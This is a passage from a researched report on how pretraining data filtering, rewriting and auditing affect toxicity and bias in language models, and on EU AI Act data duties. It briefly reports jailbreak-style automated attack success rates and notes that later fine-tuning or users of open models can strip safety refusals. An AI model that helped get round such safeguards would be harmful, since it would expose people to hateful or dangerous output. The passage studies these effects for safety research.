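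Li and colleagues explain this by how models store concepts. A model has to represent more concepts than its internal activity has dimensions, so their directions overlap. If toxic text is rare in training, the direction for toxicity may overlap heavily with other concepts, and pushing against it will disturb them too. They measure this overlap as

*E*ᵢ = max |**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*,

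where **v**ᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, scaled to length 1. The value is 0 if the direction has no overlap with any other and 1 if it coincides with another or is its exact opposite. In a tiny model with four dimensions for twelve patterns, the overlap of a rare pattern fell sharply as the researchers added more examples of it.

The evidence from the language models themselves is weaker. Classifiers that read toxicity from the attention heads were on average only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained on 25% 4chan text than in the C4 model. The 4chan model had more heads on which the classifiers were highly accurate, and steering uses those heads, but the experiment does not show that this difference caused the better results.

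The proportions of 4chan text tested also limit what developers can conclude. Toxicity after steering fell as the 4chan share rose to 10%, then increased again, though it stayed below that of the steered C4 model. The smallest share Li and colleagues tested was 5%, while Mendu and colleagues estimated that about 0.3% of FineWeb's pages are toxic in the hate and violence category. Developers can therefore learn little from Li and colleagues' results about whether to delete those pages. The 4chan posts also have a recognizable style, which may be easier for a model to learn and suppress than polite prejudice spread across many websites. Perspective API rated the output's toxicity, and a steered model could get a low score by writing hostile text politely.

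Li and colleagues also tested 200 automated attacks designed to make the models produce harmful answers. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 46% of the time on the C4 model and 38.5% on the 4chan model. With 200 attacks, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Rewriting offensive text

Developers can also keep the information in a harmful page but change how the page presents it. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and had a language model rewrite the less harmful ones with explanations and context. For example, the model turned the caption of a postcard showing a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The researchers turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, then rewrote those dialogues as lessons about why the request was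 wrong.

They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different combinations of this text, gave them ordinary safety training, and then trained them further on math problems. Even harmless further training can weaken a model's refusals. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after the math training.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered by safety score | 38.8% |
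| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals also added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons also added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags also added | About 8% |

The warning tags are markers inserted into harmful text. As the model writes, a search program discards drafts likely to be followed by a tag. The last row therefore reflects both a change to the corpus and a correction made during use.

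Training only on the safest pages made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and Maini and colleagues suggest that it had not learned to recognize harmful material. This is consistent with Welbl and colleagues' finding that filtering reduces toxic output, because a model may seldom produce an insult on its own and still write one when asked. Maini and colleagues' tests also covered many requests unrelated to hate speech, so they can't show how much rewriting reduces hateful output.

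The safety training had also brought all of the models close to zero before the math training weakened its effect. Rewriting may therefore help most with open models, which anyone can download and train further.

Follow-up work supports adding safety text but leaves the best timing unclear. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared introducing the rewritten text and refusals at the start of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60%, or never. Under ordinary use, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe, and starting after 20% or 60% worked best. Largely the same team ran this study with the same data, so it is not an independent replication.

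*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models that received either 500 million tokens of safety text or ordinary web text at the end of pretraining. On one test, later training reduced refusals by 35.7 points in the models with safety text and by 51.2 points in the others.

Rewriting can make even very offensive text less toxic. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite pairs of messages from 100,000 discussions on 4chan. The rewritten messages had lower toxicity scores than conversations the same model had invented. But a low score for the text does not show what a model trained on it would write.

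### Delete, label, rewrite or correct later

Deletion is the simplest option and has the most direct evidence for reducing a base model's toxic output. Its main drawbacks are that text is lost, the model becomes worse at recognizing toxicity, and false alarms mostly affect certain groups. Labeling the text instead of deleting it avoids the loss, but the results vary between tests. Li and colleagues compared two methods that label each sentence in the corpus by its toxicity and then prompt the model with a "non-toxic" label. These lowered the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0, but the RealToxicityPrompts score only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1.

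The timing of the warning tags also matters. When Maini and colleagues added them only after pretraining, the model complied with about 30% of harmful requests, compared with about 8% when the tags were in the pretraining corpus.

Checking a model's output can reduce toxic text more than filtering its training data. Welbl and colleagues had a model trained on unfiltered text write up to four continuations of each opening, and used a separate classifier to choose an acceptable one. The share of non-toxic openings that led to toxic text fell from 44% to 5%, compared with 17% for the strictest training-data filter. Using both brought it to 1%. However, generating several continuations takes more computation, and anyone who downloads an open model can leave out the check.

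Another approach keeps the documents but reduces the effect of their worst words during training. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) estimates how much individual tokens contribute to a model's toxicity and trains the model to suppress those that contribute most. It reduced toxicity by a factor of up to ten compared with an uncorrected model, and up to three compared with methods such as DPO.

Mild filtering and a check on the output look like the best-supported choice for a company that runs its model on its own servers. The developer of an open model has more reason to rewrite harmful text and add refusals during pretraining, because users can remove safeguards added later. Both recommendations are tentative because the models that Welbl, Longpre, Li, Maini and their colleagues trained had at most 1.7 billion weights, and larger models may learn to recognize hate speech from fewer examples.

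### Stereotypes in ordinary text

Most of these experiments measured toxic text or compliance with harmful requests, so they bear on hate speech much more than on distributional bias.

Simple arithmetic limits how much deletion can change a skew that is spread across many harmless documents. If a share *s* of the texts about an occupation describe women and a filter deletes a share *r* of those texts, the remaining share of women must lie between

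(*s* − *r*)/(1 − *r*) and *s*/(1 − *r*).

If 80% of texts about nurses describe women and a filter deletes 5% of those texts, between 78.9% and 84.2% of the remaining ones will describe women. Even a filter that deleted only texts about female nurses would barely change the stereotype.

Deletion can have a larger effect when hateful text makes up much of what a corpus contains about a group. This may help explain a result in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026), which trained small models on about 100 million words. Deleting toxic sentences lowered the models' stereotype scores, while rewriting those sentences barely changed the scores. A classifier had marked only 3.1% of the sentences as toxic, but some groups rarely appear in the corpus. Terms related to Jewish people, for instance, make up 0.008% of it. A few hateful sentences could therefore strongly influence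 what a model learns about such a group, and politer versions of them may still link the group to the same subject.

Changing the balance of the corpus is a more direct way to reduce a stereotype. For every sentence with a gendered word, Trhlik and colleagues added a copy with the genders swapped, which made the corpus about 59% larger. This clearly reduced bias, and with enough training the model performed nearly as well as before. Adding the same number of random duplicate sentences reduced bias only slightly, so the improvement came mainly from the new balance.

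These models have an older design, similar to BERT's, and the researchers measured bias by comparing pairs of sentences. The hiring experiments suggest that a lower score on such a test may do little to change whom an assistant recommends for a job.

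## How can bias be found in a corpus before training?

Developers can look for bias in a corpus by classifying its sentences or pages, searching its text, counting which words occur together, or training a small model on it. Classifiers and searches can identify pages to delete or rewrite. Counts and small models can reveal a skew spread across millions of pages that are each unobjectionable, but they don't identify which pages to change.

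### Classifying how writers describe each group

*Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a two-step method for comparing how web pages describe different groups. The method finds sentences that mention a group, then labels each sentence by its regard, meaning whether it presents the people it mentions positively, negatively or neutrally.

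To find the mentions, the software searches for 97 keywords in ten classes, including nationality, religion, race and disability. Many keywords have other meanings, as in "blind date" or "Asian cuisine". The researchers had Mixtral, an open language model, judge which meaning applied in 1,000 Common Crawl sentences for each keyword, then trained a much smaller model, RoBERTa, to do the same. For regard, Mixtral labeled 50,000 sentences per keyword, nearly five million in all, and the researchers trained a second RoBERTa model on those labels. They needed the large model only for the training labels, so the finished method takes little enough computing power to run on a great deal of text.

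The model that interprets keywords agreed moderately well with Mixtral (an average kappa of about 0.59). People who checked a few of the keywords agreed with one another and with the models about as well as the models agreed with each other, so some of the disagreement probably comes from ambiguous sentences. The regard classifier had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.91 overall and 0.82 on an average that gives rarer labels more weight. But the labels in that test also came from Mixtral models, so the scores show that the small classifier reproduces Mixtral's labels well, and any prejudice in those labels would not lower the scores.

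Udagawa and colleagues applied the method to sentences from more than three million English documents in Common Crawl. Among racial and ethnic groups, white people had the largest share of negative sentences, at over 20%. This is only weak evidence that the web is especially hostile to white people. Writers seldom mention that someone is white unless race matters to the story, so the sentences that do mention it are an unusual sample, and many are about racists and white supremacists.

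The researchers also looked for words that are unusually common near each group. For a word *w* and a group *a*, the simplest measure is

frequency score = *P*(*w* | *a*) / average of *P*(*w* | *a*′) over all groups *a*′ in the same class.

For "Arab," the words with the highest scores include "Palestinian" and "Israeli," which reveal little about stereotypes. The researchers therefore added the regard label *r*:

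combined score = min[frequency score, 3 × *P*(*r* | *w*, *a*)]

The paper divides the probability by its average over the three labels, which is always one-third. If 80% of the sentences containing both "Arab" and "terrorist" were negative, the last term would be 2.4. Because the score is the smaller of the two numbers, a word ranks high only if it is unusually common near mentions of the group and usually appears with that attitude. "Terrorist" ranks high among the negative words for Arabs, and "generosity" among the positive ones.

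Udagawa and colleagues checked the rankings against SeeGULL, a collection of stereotypes about nationalities. The 500 top-ranked words recovered 47% of the stereotypes in one of two lists and 25% in the other. The frequency score alone recovered 25% and 16%. Adding regard helped, but the method still missed more than half of the stereotypes in each list.

They then deleted negative sentences until these made up at most 1% of the sentences about any group. After this, "supremacist" was 19% as likely as before to appear in a sentence about white people. "Terrorist" was still 46% as likely as before to appear in a sentence about Arabs, presumably because many sentences that contain the word are not negative about the Arabs they mention.

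This is a severe intervention. If 20% of the sentences about a group are negative, reducing that share to 1% requires deleting about 96% of the negative sentences, or 19% of all sentences about the group. For example, the method could delete a sentence reporting that three white men assaulted someone while making racist comments. Deleting many such reports would remove facts about racist violence along with the negative association. Udagawa and colleagues did not train a language model on the balanced text, so its effect on a model is unknown.

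### Detecting stereotypes

A sentence can express a stereotype without being negative, as when it calls a nationality naturally good at math. Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, built a detector for stereotypes in general. It selects relevant sentences using a list of words for each group, and a small language model flags those that may contain a stereotype. A larger model then records grammatical and other features of each flagged sentence, and a formula fitted to human rankings converts these features into a score for the stereotype's strength.

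The features come from research on how people express stereotypes. "Women can't drive in the rain" uses a plural noun for a whole group and describes a lasting trait, while a report that one woman drove badly yesterday does neither. *Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid, 2025) tested this approach and found that models were generally good at classifying the words for the group but sometimes misclassified the behavior the sentence described.

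| Detector | Accuracy on artificial sentences | Accuracy on real sentences |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-V2, a small stereotype classifier | 93.4% | 58.2% |
| Perspective API | 83.7% | 67.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 76.5% | 68.7% |
| New detector, flagging only | 93.4% | 68.7% |
| New detector, flagging and scoring | 93.1% | 79.9% |

The artificial sentences come from StereoSet, and the real ones from a collection of news, Wikipedia articles and other web pages. Görge and colleagues chose the 134 real sentences partly because detectors disagreed about them, so ordinary text may be easier to classify. But they picked the best score threshold using the same sentences, which somewhat inflates the 79.9%. The table is still a good reason not to trust a detector tested only on artificial examples.

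The detector misses stereotypes about groups referred to by names missing from its word list, and stereotypes that run over two sentences, such as when one mentions a woman and another says "they" are bad drivers. It also takes a lot of compute to run. The collection has only 50 million tokens, but about 510,000 of its sentences contain gendered words. At the same rate, FineWeb would contain about 150 billion such sentences, so a developer would have to use a sample or train a less compute-intensive classifier on the detector's labels.

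Görge and colleagues also tested whether cleaning the text improved a model. They removed strong gender stereotypes, swapped the gender in other sentences to balance the text, and trained three existing models further on the result. These models did not do consistently better on bias tests than models trained further on the original text. Some of the apparent improvement over the untouched models came from the extra training. Without the comparison to models trained on the original text, that improvement would have seemed to come from the cleaning. But the experiment used only a small amount of training after pretraining, so it doesn't show that cleaning a pretraining corpus would fail.

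### A toxicity classifier for old books

A classifier may also need rebuilding for a different kind of text. Common Corpus is a large collection of public-domain text, much of it scanned from 18th- and 19th-century books and newspapers. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) found that a toxicity classifier built for web text tended to give higher scores to passages with many capital letters and harmless passages with words such as "army."

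Celadon is an open classifier that scores a passage from 0 to 3 for violence and for prejudice based on race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and ability. A 1 means the text implies a prejudice, a 2 that it states one clearly but not aggressively, and a 3 that it openly promotes hatred. Its developers used Meta's Llama 3.1 to label two million passages and trained Celadon on about 640,000 of them. People labeled only 15 passages, which the developers used to choose Llama 3.1 and write its instructions.

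Celadon's accuracy was 98.5% for prejudice about disability, but nearly 98% of its training passages had a score of 0 in that category, so a program that always answered 0 would have done almost as well. When the scores were weighted to correct for this, accuracy ranged from 70% to 75% across the five categories. These figures also measure agreement with a language model. Celadon's main advantage is speed. One GPU scored 100,000 passages in 5 minutes with Celadon and 205 minutes with Llama. At those rates, a billion passages would take about 830 GPU hours with Celadon and 34,000 with Llama.

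Arnett and colleagues add up each passage's five scores. Passages that total 7 or more go to a language model for rewriting. Those that total 4 to 6, or score 3 in a single category, get a content warning, and the rest stay as they are. The thresholds are lenient because public-domain text is scarce and the researchers wanted to preserve its historical character.

These rules are very lenient toward polite prejudice. A passage that clearly states a prejudice against one race, but has no other problem, scores 2 and stays unchanged. Even a passage that promotes racial hatred and calls for violence scores at most 6 if it has no other problem, so it gets only a warning. The model rewrites a passage only if it scores in at least three categories. The rules are therefore better at finding text that is offensive in many ways than text that is intensely hostile to one group.

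The Apertus developers later used the same five categories but counted any score above zero as toxic. Maini and colleagues later trained models on rewritten text, which Arnett and colleagues had not done.

### Searching the whole corpus

Someone who already knows what to look for may be able to search a corpus directly, without a classifier. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) used the search program Elasticsearch to index the German, French, Italian and Swiss German parts of FineWeb-2, a multilingual relative of FineWeb. The index lists every term with the documents and positions where it appears. A search can find exact words, phrases whose words are separated by a few others, and misspellings that differ by one or two letters, so it can catch some of the misspelled slurs that a word list misses.

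Indexing 634 GB of German text took nearly eight hours. The index can be larger than the text itself; the index for 363 GB of English text took up about 600 GB. Most searches took a fraction of a second. Searches for misspellings averaged 3.5 seconds in German, although the paper's abstract reports that all searches took under two seconds.

A search finds whatever matches the query, so it has no error rate in the usual sense, but the matches can be hard to interpret. Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched for terms from a dictionary of slurs and insults. One term, a rude German phrase for "shut up," matched a translation page, a joke encyclopedia and a shop selling a mug. A search for "vaccines cause autism" found pages promoting the claim alongside pages refuting it. The researchers also report averages of about 7,600 matches per German term, but Elasticsearch normally stops counting at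 10,000, so the true averages may be much higher.

They argue that earlier studies relied too heavily on samples, but a sample is usually enough to estimate how common something is. If 0.3% of pages are hateful, a random sample of a million pages will estimate that share to within about 0.01 percentage points. A full index is more useful for finding rare material, such as every copy of a racist essay or every page from one extremist site.

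### Counting associations

An auditor can measure distributional bias by calculating the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between words for a group and words for a job or trait.

An even simpler audit counts only how often each group appears. Görge and colleagues used the Demographic Representation score, which measures how far the groups' shares are from equal:

*DR* = ½ Σ |*s*ᵢ − 1/*M*|

Here *s*ᵢ is group *i*'s share of all the group words, and *M* is the number of groups. Their 50-million-token collection contained 592,243 male words and 235,461 female ones. The female share was 28.4%, so *DR* was 0.216 (the maximum for two groups is 0.5). The score stabilized once the word lists reached about 30 words, which suggests that this kind of audit needs little more than a short word list and a program to count matches.

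Choosing what to compare the count with is harder. Suppose that 20% of a corpus's descriptions of engineers are about women, in a country where 16% of engineers are women. The corpus is 30 percentage points from an even split but only 4 from the workforce. An auditor who wants the corpus to be accurate would change it very little, while one who doesn't want a model to assume that engineers are men would change it a great deal. As with pooled hiring audits, a total for the whole corpus can hide opposite skews in different parts, so the auditor should also count by topic and source.

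Yahia and colleagues found that pointwise mutual information (PMI) partly predicts a model's stereotyped preferences. For Pythia, they used a sample of about 21 billion tokens, or 7% of its training text. An auditor can probably work from a sample too, though rare groups would need a larger one.

*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) compared the demographic associations of ClinicalBERT, a model trained on hospital notes, with word counts from those notes. Of 32 statistically significant associations in the model, 21 went in the opposite direction from the counts, including 12 of the 15 for Black patients. The paper concludes that the model produced most of this bias itself. But ClinicalBERT was built from a model already trained on other text, so some of the associations may come from that earlier training. Also, if the model's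 associations were unrelated to the notes, we would expect about 16 of the 32 to conflict, which is not clearly different from 21.

Word counts are a sensible first check for bias in a corpus, but they should cover all the text a model learns from, and they can't reliably predict how the model will treat a particular group.

### Training a small model

Developers can also train a small model on the corpus and test that model for bias. Trhlik and colleagues used BabyLMs, which learn from about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. Training one took about 30 GPU hours, compared with more than 500 for BERT.

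To test whether the small models are a fair substitute for BERT, the researchers applied roughly eight existing debiasing methods to BERT and two BabyLMs and compared how each method changed a model's bias and general language ability. The changes correlated with those in BERT at 0.981 for the BabyLM with less training and 0.796 for the one with much more. These figures are probably too high, because the technique used, canonical correlation, is based on the weighted combination of bias and ability that matches best between two models, and with so few methods a close match can arise partly by chance.

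The experiments on training data are more convincing because they include good controls. For example, deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences hurt the model's general ability about as much as deleting toxic ones but reduced bias less. Randomly swapping references to race and gender throughout the corpus also reduced bias, as it had in an earlier experiment that used a much larger model and about 800 times as many GPU hours.

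Random variation in training makes trial models less useful for detecting small differences between corpora. If their CrowS-Pairs scores vary with the random seed as much as those of the ten Pythia models did (a standard deviation of 1.2 points), and a developer trains *k* models on each of two corpora, the difference between the two average scores will have a standard error of 1.2 × √(2/*k*). Two models per corpus are enough for a three-point difference to be at least twice its standard error. A one-point difference would take 12 models per corpus, or 720 GPU hours in total at 30 hours per model, which is more than it takes to train BERT once.

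It is also unclear how well small models predict the large ones people use today. BERT is small and old. Yahia and colleagues found that Olmo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights all acquired their biases early in training, so the general pattern seems to hold at larger sizes. But they compared corpora only in models with a billion weights, so their results don't show whether the corpus that produced the least biased model at that size would also do so at a much larger one.

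Small models are even worse for testing hiring bias. Yahia and colleagues tried the BBQ test on their early checkpoints, but many couldn't produce a valid answer even when given five examples. Trhlik and colleagues only compared sentences because BabyLMs can't handle more realistic tasks. A developer can use a trial model to find stereotyped associations, but would have to train a more capable model to test for bias in hiring decisions.

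### Which method finds which bias

Two earlier examples show how much the choice of method matters: the polite article that calls an ethnic group lazy, and the many company staff pages on which the engineers are men.

| Method | Polite article | Staff pages |
|---|---|---|
| Regard classification | Probably finds sentences that name the group, if it is among the keywords | Finds nothing, because "he" and "she" are not keywords |
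| Stereotype detector | Probably finds sentences that name the group | Finds nothing, because each biography describes one person |
| Celadon and its thresholds | May give a score of 1 or 2, which changes nothing | Finds nothing |
| Full-text search | Finds it if the auditor guesses the wording | Can count pages that mention engineers and women |
| Association counts | Reveal the stereotype only if many pages repeat it | Reveal the skew |
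| Small trial model | Reveals the stereotype only if many pages repeat it | May reveal the skew, but not where it comes from |

For the article, a model that reads whole pages and is trained to recognize prejudice as well as rudeness is the best choice. A developer could label a sample with a large model and train a smaller one on the labels, as Mendu and colleagues did with TTP and HarmFormer, but should expect to miss many pages like the article. For the staff pages, counting is more reliable and takes less compute.

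A regard classifier would recognize "female" in a job advertisement that says "female receptionist required", but would probably label the sentence neutral. One advertisement also has little effect on word counts, but a phrase search would find it immediately. None of these methods would show whether an employer had unfairly rejected women, because staff pages and advertisements don't record who applied.

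### Who can audit a corpus

All of these methods require access to the corpus, and training trial models also requires enough computing power. Researchers could study the effects of C4's word list closely because the corpus exists in filtered and unfiltered versions. In their survey of 55 technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that most developers no longer disclose the code or results of their filtering. Some give only a general description. The report on Google's Gemma, for instance, mentions rules and classifiers for removing harmful or low-quality text, but not which ones. Dolma and RedPajama were exceptions, and Dolma's developers also checked how their toxicity filter treated different dialects of English.

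A developer may have filtered its corpus even if its report doesn't mention filtering, but outsiders can't check. Testing the finished model is a poor substitute because, as the hiring experiments show, post-training can change a model's decisions so much that they reveal little about its corpus.

### What EU law requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software for recruiting and selecting job applicants, to examine their training, validation and test data for bias. They must look for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.

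These duties do not yet apply to hiring software. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published on July 24, 2026, amended the Act. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. High-risk systems built into other products have until August 2, 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

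Auditors often don't know which group each person belongs to, which makes it harder to check for bias. Article 4a of the amended EU AI Act addresses this problem by allowing providers of high-risk systems to exceptionally process sensitive personal data, such as race or religion, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must protect people's rights, and they may use this data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective.

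Article 10 applies to the company that provides the hiring system. That company may have built the system on another developer's language model and never seen the pretraining corpus. The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to describe in their technical documentation how they filtered their data and, where applicable, how they looked for identifiable biases. Regulators can request this documentation, but the public receives only a summary of the training content.
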